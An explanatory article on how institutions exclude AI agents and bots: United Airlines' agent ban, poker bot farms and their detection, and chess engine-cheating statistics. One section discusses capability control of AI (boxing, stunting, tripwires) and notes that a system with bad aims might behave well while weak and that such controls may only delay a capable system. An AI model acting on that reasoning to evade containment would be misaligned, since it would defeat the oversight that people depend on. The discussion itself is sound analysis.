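# Excluding AI agents from human institutions: how bans are enforced and whether they can control AI

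## What does it mean to exclude AI agents from an institution?

An institution excludes AI agents when it bars software that acts on its own from taking part where people may, or admits it only on terms that people do not face. Poker sites, chess federations, stock exchanges, websites and banks have such rules, some written long before AI agents existed. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have since asked whether broader exclusions, such as keeping AI systems out of markets or denying them the right to own property, could limit how much influence they gain.

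On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced that AI agents may no longer book its flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The airline wrote the ban into its contract of carriage, the terms that every passenger accepts when buying a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the airline's definition of an AI agent, which includes software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller who has an AI assistant find and book a flight is therefore in breach even after checking the fare and approving the purchase, though the traveller may enter the same details by hand.

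### Agents, bots, principals and gatekeepers

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. United's definition is wider because it also covers software that has a person approve every step. "Bot" is broader still and covers any automated participant, including a short script that uses no AI model.

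The difference between an agent and a simple bot matters to the argument over access. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the law should favour agents that users have authorised, describes older bots as fairly simple programs that perform a single function. An agent can choose among options, weigh trade-offs and change its approach. Older bots mostly did things that no human visitor could do alone, such as collecting a competitor's prices in bulk, whereas a user can limit an agent to tasks that the user could do by hand and has a right to do.

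An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. An institution here means any lasting arrangement with rules about who may take part, from a card game to a legal system. Its gatekeeper is whoever sets and enforces those rules. In the United case, the traveller is the principal and the airline is the gatekeeper. The company that built the assistant is neither, and it is not a party to the contract that forbids its product.

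People and machines also take part together, which makes it hard to separate them. A human intermediary provides a name, an account or a physical presence so that a machine can enter where only people are allowed. In machine-assisted play, a person is formally the player but software makes some or all of the decisions, as when a poker player clicks whatever a program recommends. United's rule concerns roughly the opposite arrangement, in which the software does the clicking and the person makes the final decision. A rule based only on who clicks would therefore apply to the traveller's assistant but not to the poker player's program.

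### What an exclusion rule needs

An exclusion rule is a rule that bars automated participants from an institution or from some role in it. To work, it needs a definition of whom it bars, a way to detect them, a penalty, and a gatekeeper who wants to enforce it. Rules now in force and some proposed ones show what happens when one of these is missing or inadequate.

United's definition of an agent is an example of how wording can cause trouble. The clause forbids agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy anything else from the airline, but the definition also covers software that only discovers or searches for flights. Schlappig points out that wording this broad could cover award-search tools, which frequent flyers use to find seats they can book with miles. Customers cannot tell from the clause which tools the airline objects to, and the airline can decide that later, case by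 case.

Detection has failed on much of the open web. Pattison and colleagues describe how, before 2024, websites recognised automated visitors by signs such as the name a program reported, the reputation of its network address, or a request rate no human could reach. These signs worked well against simple bots but work much less well against an agent that operates an ordinary browser, sometimes one in which its principal has already logged in, because the website receives much the same signals as it would from the principal. The terms of service may still forbid agents, but the site's operators can no longer tell which visitors are breaking them.

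The standard example of a rule without a penalty is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Most programs that collect web pages have respected the file and still do, but Pattison and colleagues name PerplexityBot, which belongs to an AI search company, among the early AI agents that disregarded it. Website owners could not use the file to penalise violations, so they turned to blocking, contract terms and lawsuits. United's rule does carry a penalty, because the airline has reserved the right to cancel any reservation that an agent makes in breach of the contract (Cross, 2026, *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*). That penalty falls on the traveller, who loses the ticket, and not on the maker of the software.

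Enforcement also depends on whether the gatekeeper wants the rule obeyed. A company that writes a rule for its own website usually does. United has a commercial reason in addition to its stated ones. According to Cross, chief executive Scott Kirby does not want a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. Governments may have no such reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI step by step without a sudden takeover, lists restricting AI from owning assets and participating in markets among the possible remedies. It adds that these restrictions would be much less effective unless widely adopted, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind countries that did not, and the strongest economies might then be those whose people had lost the most power. A government at risk of falling behind in this way has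 a reason not to enforce its own rule.

An institution's eagerness to enforce a rule doesn't prove that the rule protects anyone. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic model of who should control automated use of an account, observe that the same technical restriction can keep users safe and shut out rivals. An airline that blocks agents may be protecting its customers' payment details, its direct relationship with them, or both.

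### Bans, gates, conditions and legal incapacity

News reports and policy proposals use "ban" and "exclusion" for at least four arrangements. These fail in different ways, so evidence that one fails often doesn't show that another does.

A ban forbids AI agents from taking part in an institution, whether or not they hide that they are AI. The gatekeeper has to find them, and everyone else can carry on as before.

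A human-verification gate shifts that work onto entrants, who must each show that they are a person. The most familiar gate is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. A newer one is the personhood credential, which shows digitally that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. A gate checks for a person at only one moment, so if United relied on a gate alone, a traveller could pass it and then hand the session to an agent without breaking any rule. Under a ban, the same traveller would be in breach from the agent's first click. A gate can also mistake a real person for a machine (a false positive) and stop somebody who has done nothing wrong, which a ban on paper does not do.

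Conditional admission lets machines in if they register, identify themselves or meet a standard. The condition may be as light as carrying an agent identifier, a label or cryptographic signature that states what the agent is and who is responsible for it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has proposed a law requiring machines to disclose that they are machines. A more demanding scheme, which Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, would require an agent to have its user's explicit, revocable authorisation, keep auditable records, respect limits on how often it sends requests, and collect no more data than it needs. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could turn away any agent that failed the standard.

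Requiring permission can come close to a ban. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that the airline's updated terms let search engines index its public pages but require written permission for AI agents. A gatekeeper may withhold permission for any reason, unlike a published standard that any developer can try to meet. For agents without permission, the rule has the same effect as a ban.

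Unlike all of these, legal incapacity need not keep the agent out of anything. The agent may search, negotiate and pay, but it can hold no rights, so it cannot own what it buys or enter a contract on its own behalf. Whatever it obtains belongs to its principal or to some other person the law recognises. It could still buy a United ticket, for example, but the ticket would belong to the traveller. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets in a single phrase, but a state could restrict either without restricting the other. For example, it could bar a trading program from owning anything and still let it place orders for the firm that runs it.

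### Exclusion as a way of controlling AI

Exclusion counts as a control strategy because it limits what an AI system can do without changing its goals. An agent that cannot open a bank account keeps the same goal but has one fewer way to pursue it.

This kind of control is usually called capability control, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom begins with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which an employer wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes, and adds a newer version, in which a developer wants the same of an AI system. The developer can't rely on watching how the system behaves, because a system with bad aims might behave well while it is weak. That leaves two families of methods. According to the EA Forum's *Capability control method*, motivation selection tries to shape what the AI wants to do, while capability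 control restricts what it can do.

Bostrom's main methods of capability control, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises them, are these:

- Boxing: the developer keeps contact between the AI and the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods: the developer arranges the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves the AI's own goals, for instance through rewards or social penalties.
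- Stunting: the developer limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires: the developer tests the AI without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses a set boundary.

Exclusion from institutions is not on the list. It is closest to boxing, but boxing confines one AI system, while exclusion keeps AI systems out of one institution. A poker site or a bank can therefore exclude systems whose developers it does not know and has no reason to trust, which no developer's box can do for it. However, exclusion protects only the institution that uses it. Penalties make exclusion resemble an incentive method as well, although they usually act on the principal, who has money and an account to lose, and only indirectly on the software. The gatekeeper is also outside both of the relationships from which Bostrom starts, because it neither built the agent nor gave it a task.

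Exclusion is easily confused with other controls on AI agents. Training shapes what a model is inclined to do, and limits on computing power restrict which models anyone can build or run. An agent's developer or principal sets its permissions, such as whether it may spend money or send email. These controls all depend on someone on the agent's side rather than the institution's, while an exclusion rule is meant to hold even if the developer was careless and the principal dishonest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, gives a reason to consider both sides. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so a law that examines only the model will miss many of them. The paper recommends using the areas of law that already regulate those environments.

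Excluding AI agents from an institution shares some of the weaknesses of boxing. A boxed AI must interact with the world to be of any use, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such a sandbox can never be fully sealed off from the human economy if it is to have value, and the paper calls the extent to which events on either side can affect the other "permeability". Institutions that want some of the benefits of AI agents will also have to choose a degree of permeability, which is harder to write into a rule than a flat prohibition.

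Another objection is that capability control is only a temporary measure. *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a very capable system, and that a restrained AI may lose ground to an unrestrained one as soon as another developer is less careful. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly says that limits on AI influence will probably serve mostly as stopgaps. *Superintelligence 13* also says this view may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system could still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. The delay is useful if people take advantage of it, but whether they do depends on factors outside any gatekeeper's control.

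The economist Robin Hanson doubts the basic case for exclusion. According to the same guide, he argues that people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, even without being sure that they share the same values, and that AI systems could keep the peace in the same way. If so, excluding AI from property, contract and the courts would remove the institutions that would restrain it. But if Hanson is wrong, admitting AI would give a system with bad aims more means to pursue them. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions built to restrain people, who are roughly equal in ability, would also restrain something much more capable.

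### Judging an exclusion rule

Two tests apply to every rule of this kind: whether it keeps machines out, and what it costs people.

Evidence on how well bans keep machines out is hard to interpret, because gatekeepers can count only the machines they catch. A poker site that closes twice as many bot accounts as the year before may have improved its detection, or it may have twice as many bots. How effective a ban must be depends on its purpose. A poker site can survive a few bots that play badly, but a ban meant to keep a dangerous system away from money may fail if that system gets through once.

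Excluding agents harms people through false positives and the loss of help that agents could have given. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to save users a great deal of time and to give ordinary people services, such as brokerage and personal assistance, that mainly the wealthy now enjoy, though this is largely a forecast. Zhang and Xu identify a less visible problem, which economists call hold-up. If a platform may shut agents out at will, users and developers who foresee this will put less effort into making agents work well there. In their model, an unrestricted right for users to send agents also causes problems. Agent makers do not bear all the harm their agents cause, such as overloaded systems or leaks of other people's data, so they spend too little on preventing it. The simulations use illustrative values and do not estimate any real dispute, so they show the direction of these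 effects but not their size.

The two tests often conflict. When a gatekeeper identifies machines by their behaviour, a stricter threshold flags more machines, but also more people who type unusually fast, rely on assistive software or share a network address with a bot.

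## Have poker sites kept bots out?

Online poker sites have been closing bot accounts since the early 2010s, but bots still play on them. The sites catch some bots and refund some of the players' losses, but they do not know how many bots they miss.

A poker bot that plays well wins money from the other players, which gives its owner an unusually direct reason to break the rules. In Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*, the reporter Kit Chellel estimates that poker sites earn about $3 billion a year and that players bet perhaps $100 billion or more. Online poker also hides who is playing. Players register, deposit money and sit at an on-screen table under a first name or pseudonym, usually with a cartoon for a face, according to extracts from Chellel's reporting in Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024). Opponents see only calls,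 raises and folds, which a program can make as easily as a person can.

Machines play poker better than almost everyone. They took longer to master it than chess because players cannot see each other's cards and sometimes have to bluff. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Smithsonian magazine reported that it won about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, against five human opponents. To make money, though, a bot only has to beat the customers of a particular site, many of whom play for fun. Commercial bots were doing that years before Libratus.

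### Bot Farm Corporation

*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), published in Bloomberg Businessweek, traces the best-known bot business to a group of students in the Siberian city of Omsk. At first the students played by hand. They borrowed money from their parents and paid for friends to play in return for a share of the profits. They practised with dried pasta for chips and took private lessons in probability from a university lecturer. Within a year or two, about 50 students were coming to a dormitory each evening to play through the night.

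They then wrote a program to play for them, which they called "the brain". By 2012 it was already making money on every major poker website, according to PokerNews' *Behind the Curtain*, an interview with Chellel. One consultant estimated that more than 90% of bots at the time lost money, according to Newser's summary of a New York Times report. The brain also beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in an international computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013.

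The group grew by franchising. Partners ran their own bot farms, collections of accounts played by software, and paid for access to the brain with a share of their winnings. Poker players came to call the enterprise Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. Other groups merged with it, professional players gave advice and outside investors put in money. It eventually had a human resources department and recruited mathematics, physics and economics students from leading Russian universities. This structure made enforcement harder because a site that closed one partner's accounts did not stop the program, its developers or the other partners.

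Customers complained that they kept losing to opponents who played like robots, and the sites, fearing for their business, brought in technology to find bots. The brain's designers worked around each new defence and put much of their effort into making the bot inconspicuous. Chellel told PokerNews that software that plays almost unbeatable poker isn't difficult to get, and that the group's real skill was building a bot that "wins just enough and looks like a human". The group eventually gave up the franchise model and sold the bot to anyone who would pay, so a site could no longer solve its problem by tracking down one organisation.

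### Operators that wanted bots

In 2020 BF Corp's founders set up Deeplay, a company with offices in Novosibirsk and St Petersburg, to sell bots to the people who run poker games. These "liquidity bots" fill empty seats, because players who log on and find no game will leave. Even a well-publicised new site can't fill its tables for the first few weeks or months. The main buyers were online clubs, which are private groups that run their own games as they like. Chellel thinks new poker sites also use liquidity bots, but he infers this from their incentives and doesn't name any that do.

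An operator can adjust how much these bots win. PokerNews describes operators setting them so that customers win enough to keep playing but still lose in the long run. *Understanding poker bots*, a bot seller's marketing page for club owners, instead says that a club's own bots aim to finish each month within 3% of break-even, because the club profits from busy tables. The seller says outside bot farms, by contrast, take players' money out of the club. Customers can't tell whether they are playing against a bot, or which kind it is.

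Ordinary poker sites have a weaker form of the same motive. They live on rake, a small percentage of the money bet, and a bot pays rake like any other player. According to Newser, one bot seller said that Full Tilt, then among the largest sites, had barred about 400 of his customers and was losing $70,000 a month as a result. The seller had an interest in making the ban look costly, but a data leak in 2020 also showed how much business bots can bring. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site*, a post by a company that sells fraud detection, reports that the leak covered only part of one ring's activity and still recorded 60,000 sessions on 50 sites. The ring had won $3 million and collected another $675,000 in rakeback, the partial refund of rake that sites use to reward regular customers.

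Poker sites have a motive to enforce their bans because they depend on hobbyists. If hobbyists stop putting money in, Chellel writes in a passage quoted in Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), professionals have nobody to win from and the sites have nothing to take a percentage of. Analysts at Morgan Stanley called bots an existential problem for the industry. But hobbyists leave gradually, while a site takes its percentage of a bot's pots immediately. A large site that expects to be in business in ten years therefore has more reason to enforce its ban than a club that needs full tables tonight.

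BF Corp's founders told Chellel that they didn't make the game this way and, by his account, would argue that others would build the bots if they didn't. They now propose matching players of similar skill, so that beginners would mostly play other beginners. This might keep hobbyists in the game without anyone having to identify every bot. But a bot's owner could distort the measure of skill by having the bot play badly, and the proposal comes from people who sell bots.

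### How sites look for bots

Sites keep secret exactly how they detect bots, but the general kinds of evidence are known. Analysts study an account's decisions over many hands, looking for unnatural consistency or for several accounts with the same habits, much as chess organisers compare a player's moves with a computer's. They also look at how long decisions take and how long a session lasts without a break. The client, the program customers install to play, can check the computer for forbidden software. Shared devices, payment methods or network addresses may link accounts registered under different names. Customers also report opponents who seem suspicious.

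Results alone are weak evidence that an account is run by a bot, because short-run poker results depend mostly on luck. Suppose that a bot wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) and that the standard deviation of its results is 90 big blinds per 100 hands. It would have to play (2 × 90 ÷ 5)² = 1,296 blocks of 100 hands, or about 130,000 hands, before its average was two standard errors above zero. A bot that wins half as much would need four times as many hands, or about 520,000. Even then, the site would have shown only that the account belongs to a winning player, who could be human.

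Decisions give a site more evidence, since every hand contains several of them and luck affects them less, but they still take time to accumulate. Chellel told PokerNews that detection takes "many, many hands", so some people will always open an account, run a bot on it for a while and abandon it. He concluded that no poker site can be entirely free of bots. He had spent a year on the subject, though some of his sources were bot makers, who gain from seeming unstoppable. The delay in detection alone supports the narrower claim that some bots will always play for a time before a site catches them.

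### Closures, confiscations and refunds

A site that identifies a bot usually closes the account and confiscates the money in it. PokerStars was doing both in the early 2010s, as its security manager Michael Josem explained in an interview reproduced in Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012). Some sites also repay the bot's opponents. Confiscation takes only the money still in the account, so it deters only owners who expect to lose more than the bot will earn before the site catches it.

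888poker has published some of the more precise figures. In 2023 it closed 161 accounts for using bots and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers, which brought its refunds since 2021 to more than $1.2 million, according to Pilkington (2026), in *Latest Gambling News*. That is about $89 per refunded customer, and about 25 refunded customers per closed account. PokerNews' *Top Stories of 2024 #3* reports that 888poker paid more than $250,000 to people cheated by bots or by software-assisted players, although it isn't clear which twelve months this covers. The large sums that news outlets reported in 2026 come from a different kind of cheating, the screen-spying scandal described below.

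A site can count only the bots it catches, so these figures don't show how many remain. 888poker's 161 closures could mean it had about 200 bots and caught 80% of them, or about 1,600 and caught 10%. Refund totals have the same weakness, because a site repays only what customers lost to the bots it found. To estimate the share it catches, a site would need a list of bots from a source other than its own detection. It could take the accounts exposed in a leak like the one in 2020 and count how many it had already closed, or enter test bots and see how many its staff noticed.

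Refunds are also at the site's discretion. Poker Academy describes a player who reported many suspected bots to the site WPT Global. The site banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. It paid him an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 per bot but did not reimburse his losses. After months of unanswered questions, he published his story, and a representative replied that refunds typically take three months or more. Customers treated this way have little reason to report the next bot, so the site loses one of its sources of evidence.

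### When a person clicks and a program decides

A ban on bots is easiest to state when software plays the whole game. It is harder to rule out what poker players call real-time assistance, in which a person plays with advice from a program, because a real person owns the account and passes every identity check. The program is often a solver, which calculates a strategy that opponents cannot exploit.

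Poker players, including the best, commonly study with solvers. Looking up a situation the night before is legitimate preparation but doing so during the hand is cheating, and the record of the hand is the same either way. People who have studied for years also come to play more like the software. Chellel writes that machines have taught people "to play better, more boring poker". An analyst who looks for machine-like decisions will therefore find more of them among honest professionals over time, which raises the risk of false positives.

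One way to tell study from cheating is to find out when the player consulted the solver. ACR Poker announced in October 2026 that it was working with GTO Wizard, a company that sells a solver, to check whether situations played on ACR had been solved with its software. GTO Wizard has records of when it generated certain solutions, so a match during a tournament would be strong evidence of cheating. The check covers only one company's product, however. ACR said it aimed to extend a broader analysis to the final table of every tournament but had not yet done so.

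Many other programs do less than a solver. A tracker records hands and compiles statistics on opponents, and a heads-up display, or HUD, shows those statistics on the table during play. A table manager arranges windows and assigns actions to keys so one person can play many games at once. None of these programs chooses whether to call or fold, but each does work that the player would otherwise do. There is no obvious line between a keyboard shortcut and a full bot, and sites have drawn it in different places.

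### GGPoker's ban on outside tools

*GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (Walsh, 2026) reports that GGPoker, one of the largest poker sites, banned all third-party poker software and automation tools from running alongside its client on 15 October 2026. The site named ten programs, including the trackers PokerTracker 4 and Hand2Note, and said the list wasn't exhaustive.

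A cyberattack prompted the ban, and no one has reported that it involved bots. The attacker tampered with the updates that certain users received for Jurojin, a table manager. Some of the altered updates installed a remote-access tool that let him see his opponents' hidden cards, which made him what poker players call a superuser. Sofen (2026), in *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*, reports about 30 known targets, mostly at high stakes. Sofen quotes Jurojin as saying that the tampering lasted from June 2025 to June 2026, but Miller (2026), in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*, says it ended in January 2026. The attacker also targeted a second table manager, Intuitive Tables.

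Professional player Ignacio Moron estimates that he lost between $100,000 and $200,000 to an account in the name of "Paul Gregg", including $60,000 in 15 minutes. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) cites reporting that two sites had received warnings about the account and that one of them banned it, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reported on 30 October that players' total losses may have reached $4 million. By then, ACR had rejected refunds, after saying early in October that compensation would depend on its investigation.

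GGPoker banned every tool on the grounds that such programs may read game data or automate actions, and that the company cannot see or control how each one handles information. Its original post set out no penalties, warning period or appeal (Patrickson, *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*). A later statement supplied some of these details. From 1 December, the client would look for banned programs and warn the player, and anyone who ignored the warning could be suspended or permanently banned (USPoker, *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4*, 2026).

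Reports disagree about how much this changes. USPoker says GGPoker had long allowed HUDs and has now ended that, while Patrickson, whose site is a paid affiliate of GGPoker, says GGPoker never permitted any HUD except its own. USPoker also notes that many of the listed programs were already barred at GGPoker's tables. The client now will not run at all while one of them is open, which most affects people who play on several sites at once and use a tracker on the others.

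A rule against listed programs is easier to apply than a rule against unfair help, because the client only has to detect which programs are running. But it also stops people who were doing nothing wrong. AutoHotkey, one of the ten listed programs, is a general tool for automating keystrokes, and people use it for work unrelated to poker. Window managers such as PowerToys and Rectangle are still allowed, according to Miller. Developers who want their product off the list must remove all compatibility with GGPoker's network. GGPoker keeps its own HUD and is adding features to replace some of what players have lost. Zhang and Xu observed that the same access restriction can both protect users and shut out rivals.

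The package is a weaker defence against bots than it looks. The client can inspect only the computer it runs on, so it will not find a solver on another device. GGPoker also introduced Screen Guard, which hides the table from screenshots and remote viewers. This helps players who fear being spied on, but it is optional, so a player who wants software to read the table can leave it off. A third measure compares every decision with the cards the opponent held and flags players who are right far more often than honest play allows. GGPoker says the method identified known cheats in tests on past cases. It is well suited to catching superusers, who can see their opponents' cards, but a bot that sees only its own cards will make the mistakes that hidden information forces on everyone. To catch bots, GGPoker still relies mainly on the separate checks it had before.

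Searching customers' computers also produces false positives. On 29 September the Winning Poker Network contacted players whose machines appeared to have software that allows remote access or screen control. ACR acknowledged that people use such software for meetings and technical support, and that finding it does not prove anyone cheated. The network's screen protection can also interfere with honest players who stream their games or record sessions to review with a coach.

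### Live poker and its device rules

In a casino, a person has to sit in every seat and can play only one, so nobody can run a bot farm. The staff can also see who is playing. A player can still get help from a machine, either by consulting a device or by having a friend in the audience consult one.

Tournament organisers restrict devices and spectators. *New Rules for WSOP Paradise*, a report on a 2024 World Series of Poker series in the Bahamas, says that electronic devices were barred at the table once only three tables of players remained. Players could not put a phone on the table or the rail at any stage. The organisers also restricted spectators after supporters of Jonathan Tamayo, who won the 2024 Main Event in Las Vegas, had used a laptop near the final table. Under the new rule, officials would have removed those supporters from the tournament area, along with anyone there who was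 watching the livestream of the featured table. Officials can enforce these rules by looking around the room, but the strictest limits begin only near the end, after most players have been eliminated.

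## How do chess and programming contests keep machines out?

Computers first played in human chess tournaments as registered entrants, and organisers began to exclude them only once they had become strong. Today the concern is that players secretly use an engine, a chess-playing program. Chess officials have a statistical method for detecting this, and its false-alarm rate can be calculated. Programming contests have similar rules but weaker means of enforcing them.

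### When computers were invited

In January 1967 Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, played in the Massachusetts Amateur Championship. The state federation required the program to join before it could enter, according to the anthropology blog CASTAC. It drew one game and lost four. Chess for All Ages (2017), a chess blog, reproduces a report from the time that gives the program a provisional rating of 1239 and describes it as a beginner, capable of a couple of pretty combinations but very weak in the endgame. The report expresses the hope that the program will play regularly so that people can compare its strength with their own. Mac Hack later reached about 1400, the level of a good high-school player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

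By the late 1980s, chess machines could beat grandmasters. In 1988 Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at an open tournament in California and tied for first place with another grandmaster, Tony Miles. Machines could not win prize money there, so Miles took the first prize. In 1994 the program Fritz 3 entered a grandmaster tournament in Munich at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it beat nine grandmasters, including Garry Kasparov, Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik, and tied with Kasparov, who then won the play-off 4–1.

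The best-documented protest came at the Dutch championship in Rotterdam in May 2000, where the chess program Fritz was one of twelve participants. The grandmaster Paul van der Sterren refused to play it and accepted a loss by default. A report from the time, archived by the online forum Computer Chess Club, describes a large controversy among players and in the Dutch media over whether a computer should be allowed to take part. Fritz scored 7 points out of 11, with five wins, according to the final table in *Dutch Championship Tournament*. However, the Max Euwe Centrum (2020), a chess centre in Amsterdam, reports that only three players lost to it in normal games. Van der Sterren also finished on 7 points, and a draw with Fritz would have given him a share of second place.

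His case shows why players objected even to a machine that was ineligible for the title. Its games still counted, so it affected the human players' final rankings. As engines improved, organisers had less to learn from inviting them, because everybody already knew the engines would win.

By 2000 chess writers were discussing several players suspected of secretly using a computer, most prominently Clemens Allwermann, an amateur who had won an open tournament in Böblingen, Germany. The rules of the International Chess Federation, FIDE, now concentrate on this problem. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating to include the deliberate use of electronic devices, or of any other source of information or advice, during a game. Because taking advice from a coach breaks the same rule as using a phone, officials do not have to decide what counts as a machine. Poker sites struggle with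 that question when people play with software's advice.

### From matching moves to a z-score

Chess suits statistical detection better than poker does. It has no hidden information or chance, so an engine can evaluate every position and officials can compare its choice of move with the player's. The only method FIDE has approved for judging cheating is that of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, the title below grandmaster. *Prof. Regan’s statistical system* (Regan, 2025) explains the method to tournament officials by comparing it to tossing a coin.

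The software first counts how often the player chose the engine's preferred move. By default it covers turns 9 to 60, which leaves out most of the opening moves that players know by heart. It also measures how much worse the player's other moves were than the engine's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. It uses the same engine settings and whole games for everyone, because an accuser checking a game at home may stop the engine when it agrees with the suspect, or pick out the one sequence that looks damning.

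A raw match rate means little unless it is compared with the rate expected for the player's strength. A strong club player, rated about 2100, should match the engine on about 50% of moves. Expected rates range only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, a level very few people have ever reached. The range is narrow because many positions have an obvious best move.

The last step is to test whether the excess is larger than luck would explain. If each move is like the toss of a fair coin, the standard deviation over 100 moves is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A 2100-rated player who matches on 60 moves is 10 above expectation, which is two standard deviations, or a z-score of 2. The same match rate is more suspicious over more moves. Over 400 moves, or about a dozen games, the expected number of matches is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. A player who still matches 60% of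 the time then has a z-score of (240 − 200) ÷ 10 = 4.

Regan's system does this with two tests. A screening test scores every player in a tournament on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the results can be ready within an hour of the games finishing. It compares each player with broad averages, so it can mislead when someone has had unusually easy positions. The full test takes hours per game. It estimates how likely someone with the player's rating would be to choose each available move in each position, and combines three measures of the player's choices into one z-score. Regan reports that the full test most often clears players who looked suspicious in screening, because good moves were easy to find in their positions.

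A game by Hans Niemann, the American grandmaster at the centre of a cheating controversy in 2022, shows how much this correction can matter. Niemann matched the engine on 71% of his moves, about ten percentage points more than a player of world champion Magnus Carlsen's class usually does. But the positions were easy to play, and the model had projected 69%. Regan told The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, that Niemann had played about one standard deviation above expectation, well within the normal range.

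### How many honest players would be flagged?

A z-score above 4 arises by chance about once in 31,600 honest performances. Federations and websites test a great many people, and a million honest performances would produce about 32 such scores. Each would look like conclusive evidence of cheating if considered alone.

| z-score | Chance of an honest player exceeding it | False alarms per million honest performances | FIDE's use of the threshold |
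|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 6,210 | Supports other evidence |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 32 | None |
| 4.25 | 1 in 93,600 | 11 | Enough alone, online |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.3 | Enough alone, over the board |

Regan puts the number of player performances in FIDE's prize-giving events at nearly 100,000 a year, so about three honest players a year should score above 4 in those events alone. On Chess.com, the largest chess site, people played 23,035,551 games against each other on 17 February 2026, according to *State of Chess*, which makes about 46 million individual performances. If the site tested each one separately and closed every account above FIDE's online threshold of 4.25, it would close nearly 500 honest accounts from that day's play. Chess.com does not work this way, but at that volume a threshold that is safe for one tournament may not be safe for a website.

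How far to trust a high score also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000, perhaps one in 5,000, cheats in person, compared with about one in 50 online. Suppose that a million people play in person and 100 of them cheat. Even if all 100 scored above 4, about 32 honest players would too, so about a quarter of the people flagged would be innocent. If only ten of the cheaters scored that high, about three-quarters would be innocent. Among a million online players, there would be 20,000 cheaters and still only about 31 honest players above that score. FIDE therefore requires a higher z-score for in-person games than for online ones.

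The formula can also produce strange results at the extremes. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above the mean, to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 points from 9 games. Regan says that only the full test, not the screening, is fit for judging anyone. He has resisted making full results available on demand at tournaments, partly to prevent hasty verdicts.

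The opposite error, missing a cheater, is harder to measure. A strong player who gets help on only a few moves adds only a few matches to the count, so the score may stay in the normal range. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such players would also flag thousands of honest ones, as the first row of the table shows. Officials therefore want evidence besides the moves, such as a phone, a video or a witness. If they have it, FIDE lets them use a z-score as low as 2.50 as support. If they have only statistics, a score above the full threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. An innocent player may find this hard to do, because people can rarely prove that no one helped them.

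FIDE also protects players from baseless accusations by other players. It treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the belief that somebody is playing better than their rating. In July 2026, according to FIDE's press release, its ethics commission found that Kramnik, a former world champion, had broken rules against bullying and against false or unjustified public accusations in a series of statements about the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky and other players. Naroditsky had died by then. The commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended.

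### Searching the room

Officials in a playing hall can look for the device. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels of protection. The highest covers world championships and other top events, including any with a prize fund above €100,000. It provides for separate areas for players and spectators, secure storage for electronic devices, random and post-game checks, and at some events one fair-play official for every 50 players. The equipment list includes metal detectors, thermal cameras and scanners that detect electronics.

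Most tournaments have far fewer safeguards. At the lowest level, the organiser must put someone in charge of fair play, who may have other duties, and use at least one item from an equipment list that ranges from walk-through metal detectors to magnets. For now, even these measures are compulsory only at FIDE's world events and events it helps to fund, so a weekend tournament is more likely to rely on a busy arbiter than on a scanner.

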